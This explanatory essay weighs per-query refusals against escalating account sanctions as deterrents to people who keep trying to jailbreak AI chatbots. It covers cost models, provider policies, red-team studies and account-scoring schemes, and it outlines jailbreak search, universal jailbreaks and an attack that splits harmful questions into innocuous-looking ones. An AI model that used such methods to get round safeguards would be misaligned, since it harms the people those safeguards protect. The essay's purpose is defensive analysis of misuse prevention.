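# Escalating friction versus outright refusal as a deterrent to persistent jailbreakers

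## What refusals, graduated responses and deterrence are

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build their AI chatbots to decline certain requests, including requests for working malware or help with a biological weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, meant to make the model help anyway. Persistent jailbreakers are people who keep trying after the model has refused, on one account or several. A company can deal with them in two ways. Per-query refusal means declining each request as it comes, with no consequence for the account. A graduated response adds consequences for the person that grow stronger as violations accumulate, from warnings and delays to suspension and a report to the police.

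Daniel, an invented user, wants a program that steals saved passwords from other people's computers. One evening he asks a chatbot for it and is refused. He keeps rewording the request, and by midnight the chatbot has refused him twenty times.

If the provider can only refuse, Daniel faces no other consequence. His account works as it did that afternoon, and he has used up an evening but paid nothing extra. His twenty-first attempt goes to the same model with the same rules as his first, and he now knows twenty wordings that fail. If this attempt works, the twenty refusals will only have delayed him.

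Under a graduated response, with thresholds made up for this example, the provider logs every refusal against Daniel's account. After the fourth, it sends him a notice explaining which rule he is breaking and what will follow. After the eighth, it closes the conversation and he has to start a new one. From the tenth, he must wait several minutes between messages, and after the fourteenth his account loses all advanced help with computer security, including help with legitimate work. At the eighteenth, the provider suspends the account, so he needs a new one for attempts nineteen and twenty. Whether any of this stops him depends on whether he believed the notice, how much he needed the old account and how easily he can open another. If Daniel is a student testing his own laptop, he is a false positive, a legitimate user wrongly flagged as a misuser, and the graduated response has done him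 far more harm than twenty refusals would have.

### How a chatbot refuses

Refusal comes partly from the model itself. Developers train it on examples of requests it should decline, and on known tricks for getting round that training, until it usually declines. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports that the model responded safely to 99.8% of test prompts about severe biological misuse and avoided needlessly refusing 97.8% of harmless biology prompts. SecureBio, an outside group, tested the model together with its other safeguards on a different set of questions, and found that the system refused 82.9% of those SecureBio thought it should. Some requests still get through, and persistent jailbreakers look for them. These scores come from test sets and are not rates for ordinary traffic, though OpenAI's set includes some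 prompts from real use, along with synthetic prompts and others from red-teaming, in which testers stage attacks on the model.

The other part is a set of classifiers, separate programs that sort text into categories and can stop an answer the model would otherwise give. OpenAI describes two arrangements. The first, for higher-risk uses, has a classifier that monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If this activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a second check determines whether to block it or let it resume. The second covers all conversations. A fast classifier picks out those that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, which reasons about the answer and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category.

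Both parts judge what is in the conversation, and a single request is weak evidence about the person who typed it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Harmful use can also go unnoticed. OpenAI points out that a user can combine steps that are each permissible, across several sessions, accounts and tools, into something harmful. A system that checks one request at a time cannot detect this, which is a reason, separate from deterrence, to keep a record of the account.

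### The steps beyond a refusal

From mildest to most serious, the further responses run roughly as follows.

1. Logging. The provider records the attempt against the account and may watch it more closely afterwards. The user sees nothing.
2. A warning, which tells the user that the provider has noticed.
3. Ending the conversation. The user keeps the account but loses the thread.
4. Throttling, which means limiting how many requests the account can make, or how fast.
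5. Restricting capabilities: the account still works, but the model declines a wider range of requests or the user loses access to the most powerful features.
6. Suspension, for a time or for good. A permanent suspension is a ban.
7. Referral to the police or another authority, the only step with consequences outside the service.

Providers can skip steps when they escalate. Anthropic says it may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access", but does not say how many violations would trigger each. When it detects child sexual abuse material, it reports it to the authorities without first trying milder measures. OpenAI lists extra monitoring, a more restrictive blocking setting, loss of advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities and, where concern is higher, suspension or a ban. It may also prompt the user to apply for a "trusted access" programme, in which vetted researchers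 and defenders get help that other users are refused. This gives users who were flagged by mistake an alternative to further restrictions.

The same list shows how far refusals and account-level responses have merged. For accounts it rates as higher-risk, OpenAI can switch on a stricter version of the model's refusal training, under which the model declines most "dual-use" security requests, those that could serve an attacker or a defender. A person's history therefore changes what the model will refuse. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy included a similar step between a warning and a suspension, in which the company could adjust the safety settings of the user's product.

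A consequence can also be very mild. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards its models, which takes effect on 12 November according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company means it for "extreme cases" and exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and the testing of models. The main response is for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to end the conversation. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reported this from a post on the social network X and noted that the rule does not mention banning users, although the policy's general suspension clause still covers it.

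Closing the thread is almost no penalty. The user cannot add to it but can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and try again, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*. Anthropic's chief reason for the feature was "model welfare", the idea that a model might have interests worth protecting, and closing the thread may be enough for that purpose. A jailbreaker who had built up a long conversation would lose slightly more than an abusive user does, but could recover most of it by editing an earlier message.

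OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse requests and sanction users, so treating the two approaches as alternatives would be artificial. The questions to answer are how much sanctions after a refusal change the behaviour of the people refused, and whether that change justifies sanctioning some legitimate users by mistake.

### Four effects that share the name of deterrence

At least four things can reduce misuse, and they fail in different circumstances. People in this field often call any such reduction "deterrence".

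Deterrence in the strict sense is a person's choice to hold back because they fear a sanction. For it to work, the person must know that the sanction exists, think it likely to reach them, and have something to lose by it. Criminologists describe the threat by its certainty, speed and severity. Certainty is the chance that a violation brings any sanction, speed is how soon the sanction follows, and severity is how much it hurts the person. Criminologists generally find that certainty deters more than severity.

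Friction is any added time, money, effort or risk that an attacker must bear to continue. It can work without fear, since a ten-minute wait delays an attacker by ten minutes whether or not he read the warning. A refusal is itself a small form of friction. To defend against biological and chemical misuse of its general products, OpenAI relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans to create meaningful friction". The company expects would-be attackers to probe persistently for technical content. It worries less about one answer getting past one layer of defence, because it hypothesises that a real attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps.

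That argument is sensible, but friction that builds up over a hundred exchanges hinders someone who needs a hundred answers far more than someone who needs one. OpenAI also presents the claim about biological weapons as a hypothesis. The sentence groups responses that work differently, since refusals and blocks make the next answer harder to get, while a banned user needs a new account to continue. OpenAI does not claim there that any of these responses frightens people off.

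Incapacitation means stopping people from acting by removing their means to act, regardless of what they would choose. A suspension incapacitates Daniel completely on the suspended account, but elsewhere only to the extent that he can't regain access. The replacement cost is the money, time and risk it takes him to regain access. Displacement is when he moves the misuse to a second account, another company's chatbot or a model he can download and run himself. The first provider's figures then improve even though the misuse continues. A single company can lock someone out of only its own service.

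The remaining effect is to deprive the attacker of information. Each time a request is refused immediately, the attacker learns that the wording failed and can change one thing and try again. OpenAI let the outside firms it hires to attack its safeguards see which stage of the defences had blocked a request, and wrote that they could then probe weak points "far more systematically" than ordinary access would have allowed. By the same logic, attackers should search more slowly if they get less feedback than an ordinary user.

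A warning can frighten users only if they see it, but they then learn that the provider has detected them, and roughly when. Silent logging keeps the detection hidden but frightens nobody. A provider that wants both to frighten users and to hide its detection has to decide which matters more for the users it faces.

### Who keeps trying

Those people differ a great deal, so the table sorts them by motive, budget and what they have to lose. The entries are rough, and one person can move between rows.

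| Who | Motive | Budget | What they have to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user | To see what happens | A few minutes | An account they use for school or work |
| Hobbyist | Challenge, fun, standing among peers | Many evenings, little money | Access to something they enjoy |
| Good-faith researcher | Finding flaws so that someone fixes them; pay or publication | Working hours, sometimes a grant | Tools and standing they need for the job |
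| Paid criminal | Money | Whatever the proceeds justify | Profit, and liberty if the police identify them |
| Lone actor seeking a weapon | Grievance or ideology | Savings and perhaps months of time | Secrecy, then liberty |
| State-backed team | Espionage or sabotage | Staff, money and spare accounts | The secrecy of the operation |

The best direct evidence covers the first three rows and comes from *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), which is based on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Most interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and many also worried about what the technology might do if nobody tested it openly. Some did it for a living, one wanted to be hired to do it, and many mentioned the social credit that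 comes from posting a good result. Apart from the professionals, most said a single attack took between fifteen minutes and an afternoon, and one described getting "trapped for an hour or two" in something he had not planned to try.

This is a problem for any measure that works by wasting time. Losing an hour matters to a criminal with a quota, but a hobbyist spends that hour for fun. A harder barrier may make a better game, which one interviewee said jailbreaking had become. The threat of losing the account could deter a hobbyist more than any delay, though Inie and colleagues did not ask about sanctions. They did find that people shared their discoveries on Twitter, Reddit and private channels. The person who finds a jailbreak may therefore never meet the person who misuses it, and suspending the finder does not stop others from using it.

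*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a larger survey of chatbot users, found similar motives. In it, 14.2% of participants said they had jailbroken a chatbot to explore its capabilities and limits, 13.4% for entertainment and 13.2% to get specific information, and some gave more than one reason. Jailbreakers were slightly more often young and male, and rated their own knowledge of chatbots higher. A provider would most like to break down the third motive further, because someone seeking information that a chatbot withholds may be Daniel, a novelist, or a nurse whom the model has refused by mistake.

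Neither study provides much evidence about the last three rows. Inie and colleagues recruited people who shared their work openly, and concede that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. Their description of the activity as "non-malicious" is true of that sample, but it also follows partly from how they defined the activity. The claims below about the more dangerous attackers are inferred from those attackers' situation.

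A paid criminal treats an account as a business expense, so suspension deters him to the extent that it makes replacing the account cost more than the account earns. He has little to lose by ignoring a warning on an account he bought last week. A lone actor may have a single account in his own name, and he has more to fear from being noticed than from being refused, so referral to the police is the step most likely to deter him and losing a subscription the least likely. A state-backed team can replace almost anything a provider takes away, and its members rarely face arrest, so the provider can do little except raise the team's costs and limit what it learns. OpenAI also lists insiders and autonomous AI agents as threats, and it is hard to see what an agent would have to lose.

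Anthropic prohibits jailbreaking without its prior authorisation, whatever the purpose, so a well-meaning researcher who has not asked first breaks the same rule as a hobbyist or a criminal. All three may look alike in the logs. A threat of suspension is most likely to stop the researcher, who depends on the account and has a reputation to protect.

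## What a refusal costs an attacker who keeps trying

Suppose Daniel has no reputation to protect and ignores every warning. The provider can't frighten him, but he will give up if getting the program he wants takes more time and money than it is worth to him. A short calculation shows how much of that time and money is due to refusals and how much is due to losing accounts.

### The expected cost of a first success

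Let c be the cost of one attempt, in fees and time, and p the chance that it succeeds. After each failure the provider suspends the account with probability b, and a replacement costs K. Let E be the amount Daniel should expect to spend before his first success. He pays c for the next attempt whatever happens. With probability 1 − p it fails, in which case he loses bK on average to suspensions and is back where he started, still expecting to spend E. Therefore

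E = c + (1 − p)(bK + E)

which rearranges to

E = [c + (1 − p)bK] / p

Suppose, with invented values, that one attempt in a hundred succeeds (p = 0.01) and each costs five cents (c = $0.05). If the provider only refuses, b is zero, and Daniel expects to make a hundred attempts and spend $5.00. If the provider also suspends his account after one failure in five (b = 0.2), he expects 99 failures before his success and loses about twenty accounts. His total rises to $44.60 if a new account costs $2. If it costs $200, the total is $3,965, of which $3,960 goes on accounts.

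The suspension rate b and the replacement cost K matter only through their product, bK, the average loss per failure. Suspending after one failure in five when accounts cost $20 has the same effect as suspending after one in fifty when they cost $200. A provider with mediocre detection can therefore make up for it if its accounts are hard to replace. But if either number is close to zero, a high value of the other doesn't help. A provider that suspends after every failure but hands out free accounts a minute later deters almost no one. Raising b usually means acting on weaker evidence and suspending more legitimate users, and raising K tends to burden every new customer.

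E is also only an average. With p at 1%, half of all attackers succeed by their 69th attempt, but 37% still haven't succeeded after 100 attempts, and 5% haven't after 300. An attacker with a small budget may give up long before the average, or succeed on the third try.

### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts are less independent than that. A model that refuses one wording will often refuse a slight variation for the same reason, so twenty similar attempts may be no more likely to succeed than two or three different ones.

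Attackers also differ in skill. If one attacker in ten succeeds 10% of the time and the other nine never succeed, the average success rate is 1%, but the $5.00 figure applies to none of them, because the skilled attacker pays 50 cents and the others pay until they quit. To know its exposure, a provider needs to measure the success rate of its most skilled attackers separately.

Learning makes matters worse for the provider, because p can rise as the attacker finds out from refusals what fails. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research non-profit FAR.AI, provides some evidence of how much experience helps. It tested 1,000 candidate jailbreaks generated at random from known components, and another 500 specified by an experienced tester, against four leading models. The aim was to find universal jailbreaks, defined as those that work on at least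 three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random candidates qualified in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. An attacker with that much experience fails less often and so loses fewer accounts.

Automation lowers c, the cost of each attempt. When Daniel types each message himself, c is mostly his time, but when a program makes the attempts, c falls to the price of the computing. The cost of refusals alone, c/p, falls with it. The loss per failure, bK, stays the same because the provider can suspend an account whether a person or a program is using it. The account therefore makes up a larger share of the total cost, at least until attackers also automate opening accounts.

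Timm and colleagues estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They multiplied the price of an attempt, taken from the provider's published rates, by the number of candidates tried before one works and the number of attempts per candidate. On average, a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that if one exists, an attacker using their method would have to spend more than $14,000 to find it. They caution that the figures assume their own tools, so they are better for comparing models than as real prices.

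Their formula counts only refusals and blocks, not lost accounts, which could add a lot to the attacker's costs. The first round of the random search sent eight harmful requests for each of 1,000 candidates, or 8,000 requests per domain to each model. If a provider had refused them all and suspended an account for just one in every hundred refusals, the attacker would have lost 80 accounts per domain, or $16,000 at $200 per account.

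### Attempt budgets and expert hours

If attempts are independent, a model that resists 99% of single attempts has an 82% chance of resisting all of the first twenty, a 37% chance of resisting a hundred and almost no chance of resisting a thousand. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-6 Astra against repeated attempts by automated attackers that could read the model's answers and change strategy over several turns. For a budget of n attempts, OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. The test left out the classifiers that accompany the model in the product, so it probably understates how hard it would be for a real user to get unsafe help.

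A related test illustrates how small chances add up over repeated attempts. The security firm Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing a task, an attack known as prompt injection. Over fifteen attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and the scenarios equally hard, those figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt.

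For human attackers, the usual measure is how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compares two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. One took ten minutes of expert time to jailbreak and the other more than seven hours, about forty times as long. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and it expects novices to take far longer than its experts. Protection can also be much weaker for some harmful requests than for others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk, the institute's researcher Davies reported five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests.

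These times have not risen as sharply with newer models. In spring 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The institute also found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security vendor summarising OpenAI's account. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks it was told about, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

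That may seem inconsistent with the $14,000 that Timm and colleagues give for a version of the same model, but the difference is probably due to the kind of attacker. FAR.AI ran a fixed list of candidates and deliberately left out methods that adapt to the model's replies, whereas a human expert adapts all the time. The $14,000 is a price for unskilled automated search, and a skilled person with a free day might pay much less.

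OpenAI hired four outside firms to look for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and the company says it has put mitigations in place. Those searches had access to the model's private reasoning and to internal policies, which outsiders lack. One measured part of the search effort used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip, counting only what was used to run the model under attack. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

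The UK institute tests in partnership with the companies, so its experts presumably don't lose accounts along the way. Their hours therefore measure refusals and classifiers, much as FAR.AI's dollars do. Nobody in these studies measured how long the same search takes when the provider keeps suspending the searcher. (The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* does propose feeding the measured effort into an estimate of risk.)

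### Paying once and paying for every use

The formula covers costs only up to the first success, but attackers usually continue past it. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a universal jailbreak as a "reusable key", which makes it worth far more than a single answer. If Daniel spends $3,965 finding a jailbreak and uses it for a thousand answers, the search has cost him less than $4 an answer. If he then posts it online, the people who copy it pay nothing for the search.

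Friction during the search is thus a cost that one person pays once. Detection during use works differently. Suppose the provider also notices each successful use with probability d and suspends the account. Where S is the cost of the search, m answers cost

S + m(c + dK)

Suppose the chance of detecting each successful misuse, d, is 5%, and each detection costs the attacker K = $200. Someone who copied Daniel's jailbreak, and so didn't have to search for one, would pay $5 for a hundred answers if the provider never looked for successful misuse. With detection, he expects to pay $1,005 for every hundred answers.

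However, detecting a success is harder than detecting a failure. The safeguards have already recognised an attempt when they refuse it, while a working jailbreak has got past the checks that run during the conversation. d is therefore likely to be well below b. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets out the company's protections for models that might help people build weapons. One remedy it describes is to examine conversations afterwards with more powerful classifiers, which then don't have to keep up with the user.

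A provider that finds a jailbreak in use can also fix it, which forces the attacker to search for a new one. In one experiment, Anthropic had a language model generate variations on known jailbreaks, then trained a classifier on them. The success rate of later attacks from the same testing programme fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. The new classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of one set of ordinary biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, but the report contains no data on actual availability.

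Reusing a jailbreak on new questions can also take considerable work. Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four spent at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after seven answers, the eighth took at least three more hours of active work. The challenge used earlier versions of the classifiers. Anthropic warns that the deployed versions, which are smaller and have a lower target for false positives, might be less robust.

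Anthropic's top reward for a universal jailbreak was $26,000, which it compared to paying a skilled tester $520 an hour for fifty hours. The reward gives the finder a reason to report a jailbreak instead of selling or posting it, unless someone else offers more.

FAR.AI points out in its announcement that someone refused by one model will probably try several. Daniel's real cost is then the lowest price of breaking any model that can do what he wants. A provider that has raised the cost of breaking its own model to $3,965 has protected its own service but hardly changed Daniel's prospects if an equally useful model costs $58 to break.

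### Weeks of help, or one answer

The number of answers an attacker needs to cause harm determines whether the search for a jailbreak or its use deserves more attention. Anthropic assumes that the most likely route to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon involves people without expertise who need "dozens of queries" over weeks or months. OpenAI similarly hypothesizes that a real attacker would need repeated troubleshooting.

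If the assumption is right, detection doesn't have to be very good. A provider that notices 5% of harmful answers has a 92% chance of noticing at least one in a series of fifty. The attacker would lose two or three accounts on average, which would cost him only about $500 at $200 each. The greater threat to him is that someone at the provider reviews the conversations, fixes the jailbreak or calls the police while he still needs help.

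The premise comes from consultations with experts and has not been tested against actual cases, which are scarce. Anthropic concedes that a novice might get most of the benefit quickly, by having the model write a plan and then carrying it out over months without further help. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis and says its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough.

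Fifty hours is a long time for a hobbyist, but someone prepared to spend months on a weapon can spend another week on a jailbreak. Anthropic responds that this attacker would have to find the jailbreak well before the many people searching for rewards or recognition do, because the company fixes the ones it learns about. This holds only if both find the same jailbreaks. An attacker who finds an unusual one and keeps quiet about it could have longer to use it than the company expects.

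Anthropic was also reassured to find that most jailbreaks made the model's answers worse, which would matter a great deal to a novice who needs every step to be right. This looks less reassuring now, because the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks extract information nearly as accurate as that from a similar model with no safeguards, and Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss of quality disappears as models become more capable.

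Many harms require only one success, and Daniel wants only one program. If his twenty-first attempt produces a working copy, the provider can suspend him a minute later, but he will still have the program and can run it on any number of computers or give it away. Suspension at that point prevents only further requests. A convincing fraudulent letter or a working exploit also remains usable after the account is suspended. To prevent these harms, the provider has to stop the attacker before he succeeds, through refusals and consequences for failed attempts. A penalty after he succeeds can still deter him, but only if it affects more than his account, as a report to the police does.

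More capable models make the two cases harder to tell apart, because one request can now start a great deal of work. In a supervised test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a goal and a set of tools, and the model worked for 29 hours, without expert guidance on the research, before it first broke into a web browser. A count of requests would miss almost all of that work, but a provider monitoring it would still have 29 hours to stop it. For long tasks like this, the time the model spends working is therefore a better measure of exposure than the number of user messages.

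### If refusals were nearly perfect

A defender of refusals could reply that the solution is to lower p, because a model that almost never complies with jailbreaks would need no suspensions, and legitimate users would not be suspended by mistake. The table shows the effect of lowering p in the formula, with c still at five cents and the provider again suspending after one failure in five.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Refusals alone | With suspension, new account $2 | With suspension, new account $200 |
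|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.50 | $4.10 | $360.50 |
| 1% | $5.00 | $44.60 | $3,965 |
| 0.1% | $50 | $450 | $40,010 |
| 0.01% | $500 | $4,500 | $400,460 |

Better refusals help, since each tenfold drop in p multiplies the attacker's cost by about ten in every column. They help most where failures also cost money, because p divides the whole sum, including the part spent on accounts. When p is 0.01%, refusals alone raise the cost to $500, which would discourage a curious user but barely inconvenience a criminal who expects to earn thousands. For the same model, adding suspension raises the cost to $400,460 if accounts cost $200 each.

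Sanctions for failed attempts depend on refusals just as much. If every attempt succeeded, p would be 1, there would be no failures to punish, and the account term would drop out of the formula. Suspending users is therefore a poor substitute for a model that refuses well.

Real improvements in refusal show the same interaction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. The remaining 41% and 8.5% come from hostile test prompts, but they can stand in for p. With refusals alone, the expected cost rises from 12 cents to 59 cents, a roughly fivefold increase on a trivial sum. With the invented suspension rate and $200 accounts, it rises more than sevenfold, from about $58 to $431, because a model that refuses more often also gives the provider more failed attempts to act on.

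The objection would hold if p were so low that c/p exceeded what any attacker would spend. That may already be close to true for an unskilled attacker facing the best-defended models. It was not true for the experts at the UK institute on any system they had tested, and others can use a jailbreak that one expert finds without repeating the work.

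## Linking attempts to an account and avoiding mistaken sanctions

The suspension rate b in those calculations is based on the assumptions that the provider knows which failed attempts came from the same person and that this person is misusing the service. A provider could raise b by suspending every account at its first refusal, without checking for misuse, but within a day this would lock out many nurses, novelists and security engineers who were using the service legitimately.

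### Turning refusals into a score

To act on repeated attempts, a provider first has to record the time, account, policy category and some measure of the classifier's confidence for each flagged request. It then weights each flag by severity. The weights should rise steeply, or twenty borderline questions about picking locks would outweigh one request for a nerve agent. Anthropic uses a similarly steep draft scale to rate how dangerous a cybersecurity jailbreak is. It has five levels, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

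Old flags should count for less than new ones, because people change jobs, finish courses and lose interest. One simple method is to halve a flag's weight after a fixed period. With a period of 30 days, an account's score is

score = sum over all flags of [severity × confidence × ½^(days since the flag / 30)]

Suppose Daniel spreads his requests over two months instead of one evening. The provider gives 1 point for a borderline request, 4 for a clear breach and 16 for a dangerous one. At a score of 5, a more capable model reads the account's recent conversations, and at 10, a person reads them. These point values and thresholds are invented.

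| Day | What Daniel asks for | Carried over | Added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where browsers keep saved passwords | 0 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30 | A password stealer, in four wordings | 0.25 | 3.2 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.6 | 5.85 |
| 60 | A version that spreads by itself | 2.93 | 16 × 0.5 = 8 | 10.93 |

Each of the four wordings on day 30 would earn 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 points on its own. But they are nearly the same evidence, so the provider counts the first in full and the others at a quarter. Without that discount, Daniel would have had 13 points, and his case would have gone to a human reviewer the same evening. If he had stopped there, his discounted score would have fallen to 0.7 by day 120.

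These choices all have drawbacks. A short half-life quickly lowers a student's total, but it does the same for an attacker who is willing to wait. The discount for repeats protects someone who keeps rephrasing an honest question after a mistaken refusal, yet repetition is also the main thing that distinguishes a persistent jailbreaker from a curious user. Some requests, such as a credible request for help with a nerve agent, are so serious that they should go to a person at once, whatever the account's total.

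OpenAI says that accounts reaching defined risk thresholds for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity may go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human. The company may also act against dual-use requests if it sees signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". It gives the example of repeated attempts at exploit chaining, which combines several security flaws into one attack. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds, and it says they differ between products and will change. Keeping them secret makes it harder for attackers to stay just below them, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether they are reasonable.

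One person may hold several accounts, so a provider may want to add up the scores of accounts that share a payment card or a device. But families share cards and universities share networks, so the provider should carry over only part of a score when the link is weak. Firmer links require identity checks, which every honest customer also has to go through.

Thousands of people can also use a model through a single account. This is common on the API, through which other companies build a model into their own products. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds of violating behaviour "across their entire API account", so a company that runs a homework app could receive a warning because of a few of its pupils. OpenAI lets API customers attach a "safety identifier" to their traffic so that OpenAI can attribute behaviour to one end user and sanction only that user. The identifier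 is optional, and it works only if the customer assigns it honestly and notices when one person signs up twice.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

A score that adds up flags misses users whose requests are never flagged. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Many people have an innocent reason to ask whether fireworks are legal. In another case, which OpenAI had reported, fraudsters used language models at each step of applying for jobs under false identities, a process in which individual requests, such as one for a cover letter, can look innocent.

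To measure the problem, Brown and colleagues built a benchmark of fifty multiple-choice biology questions, which they revised in April 2026. They kept only questions that safety-trained models refused and a weak model without safeguards usually got wrong. The simulated attacker used the weak model to split each question into milder ones, sent those to a strong model, and had the weak model work out an answer from the replies. When asked the questions directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time. The best of four conventional jailbreaks raised that to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to between 45% and 51%, depending on how well the weak model had been trained to split them.

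Conventional jailbreaks worked about as well as division, and sometimes better, against models that refused less. Stronger refusals may therefore push attackers towards requests that are harder to detect. Division helped less on a set of cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of those to begin with.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could tell the divided requests from harmless ones. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a small safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on conventional jailbreaks and 0.60 on divided requests. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. This training made the test easier than real use, because a provider will rarely have examples of the exact attack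 it faces.

The alternative is a "stateful" defence, which stores earlier requests and judges the user as a whole. Keeping only the latest requests works badly, because a harmful one is dropped once enough harmless ones have followed it. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to thirty of the most suspicious requests from each user's history of 10 to 400 requests, and gave them to a model that labelled the user harmful or benign. The score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small trained classifier, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger model better able to reason over a list.

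A provider considering suspensions also needs to know what share of flags are correct. Brown and colleagues set the detectors to catch 90% of the harmful cases. When one in a hundred of a harmful user's requests was harmful, 13.0% of the stateful defence's flags were correct, compared with 1.5% when the classifier judged each request separately. At one in four hundred, the figures were 18.4% and 0.4%. Keeping a memory of earlier requests made the flags much more accurate, but more than four in five were still wrong.

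Brown and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of flags that are wrong: in every row of their results, it equals one minus the share of correct flags. This can mislead because the term usually means the proportion of innocent users whom the system flags, which could be far lower. Innocent users in the test also asked about the same hazardous subjects as the harmful ones, which made them harder to tell apart than most innocent users on a real service would be. But attackers are probably much rarer on a real service, which makes each flag less trustworthy.

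The stateful defence relies on the provider being able to trace all of a user's requests to one identity. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could spread requests over several accounts, but argue that this costs money and may leave a detectable pattern. They cite an espionage campaign in which the attackers broke their intrusions into plausible steps. Anthropic disrupted the campaign, partly by banning the accounts.

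Sometimes the provider cannot connect requests even within one account. OpenAI describes this problem for a different monitor, which looks for AI agents that exceed their user's instructions. Some API requests are stateless, meaning that they carry no lasting identifier for the conversation. The monitor can check each request, but it cannot join them into a complete sequence or automatically pause the conversation. OpenAI doesn't say that its misuse monitor has the same limits, though any monitor would struggle to reconstruct a conversation from unlabelled requests. OpenAI could presumably still count flags against the customer's account, since the customer has to identify itself to be billed.

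Under zero data retention, a provider promises some customers not to store what they send. OpenAI says that honouring this promise means it cannot always give a detailed explanation when it pauses or ends a conversation. The same would apply to a suspension for misuse. The provider could keep a score without keeping the text behind it, but then neither a human reviewer nor the person handling an appeal would have anything to read unless the customer had kept its own records.

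### Why most flags on a large service are wrong

Even a detector much better than those in the benchmark would mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare. For example, a hypothetical service has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to persistent attackers, and its detector flags 80% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 8,000 attackers and 99,990 innocent users, so only about 7.4% of flags would be correct. If the provider suspended every flagged account, it would suspend twelve or thirteen innocent users for each attacker.

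Sending all the flags to human reviewers would avoid most of those suspensions, but at ten minutes each it would take 18,000 hours. The provider might therefore wait for a second flag. If the second flag is independent of the first and equally accurate, 6,400 of the attackers and only about 100 of the others will have both, so about 98.5% of the accounts with two flags will belong to attackers. Reviewing those 6,500 accounts would take less than 1,100 hours, but 3,600 attackers would escape instead of 2,000.

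Nearly all of that improvement depends on the flags being independent, meaning that an innocent user who has already received one flag is no more likely than any other innocent user to receive another. This is plainly false for a security researcher who writes exploits for a living, because the work that got her flagged once is likely to get her flagged again. Suppose half of the innocent users with one flag get a second for the same reason as the first.

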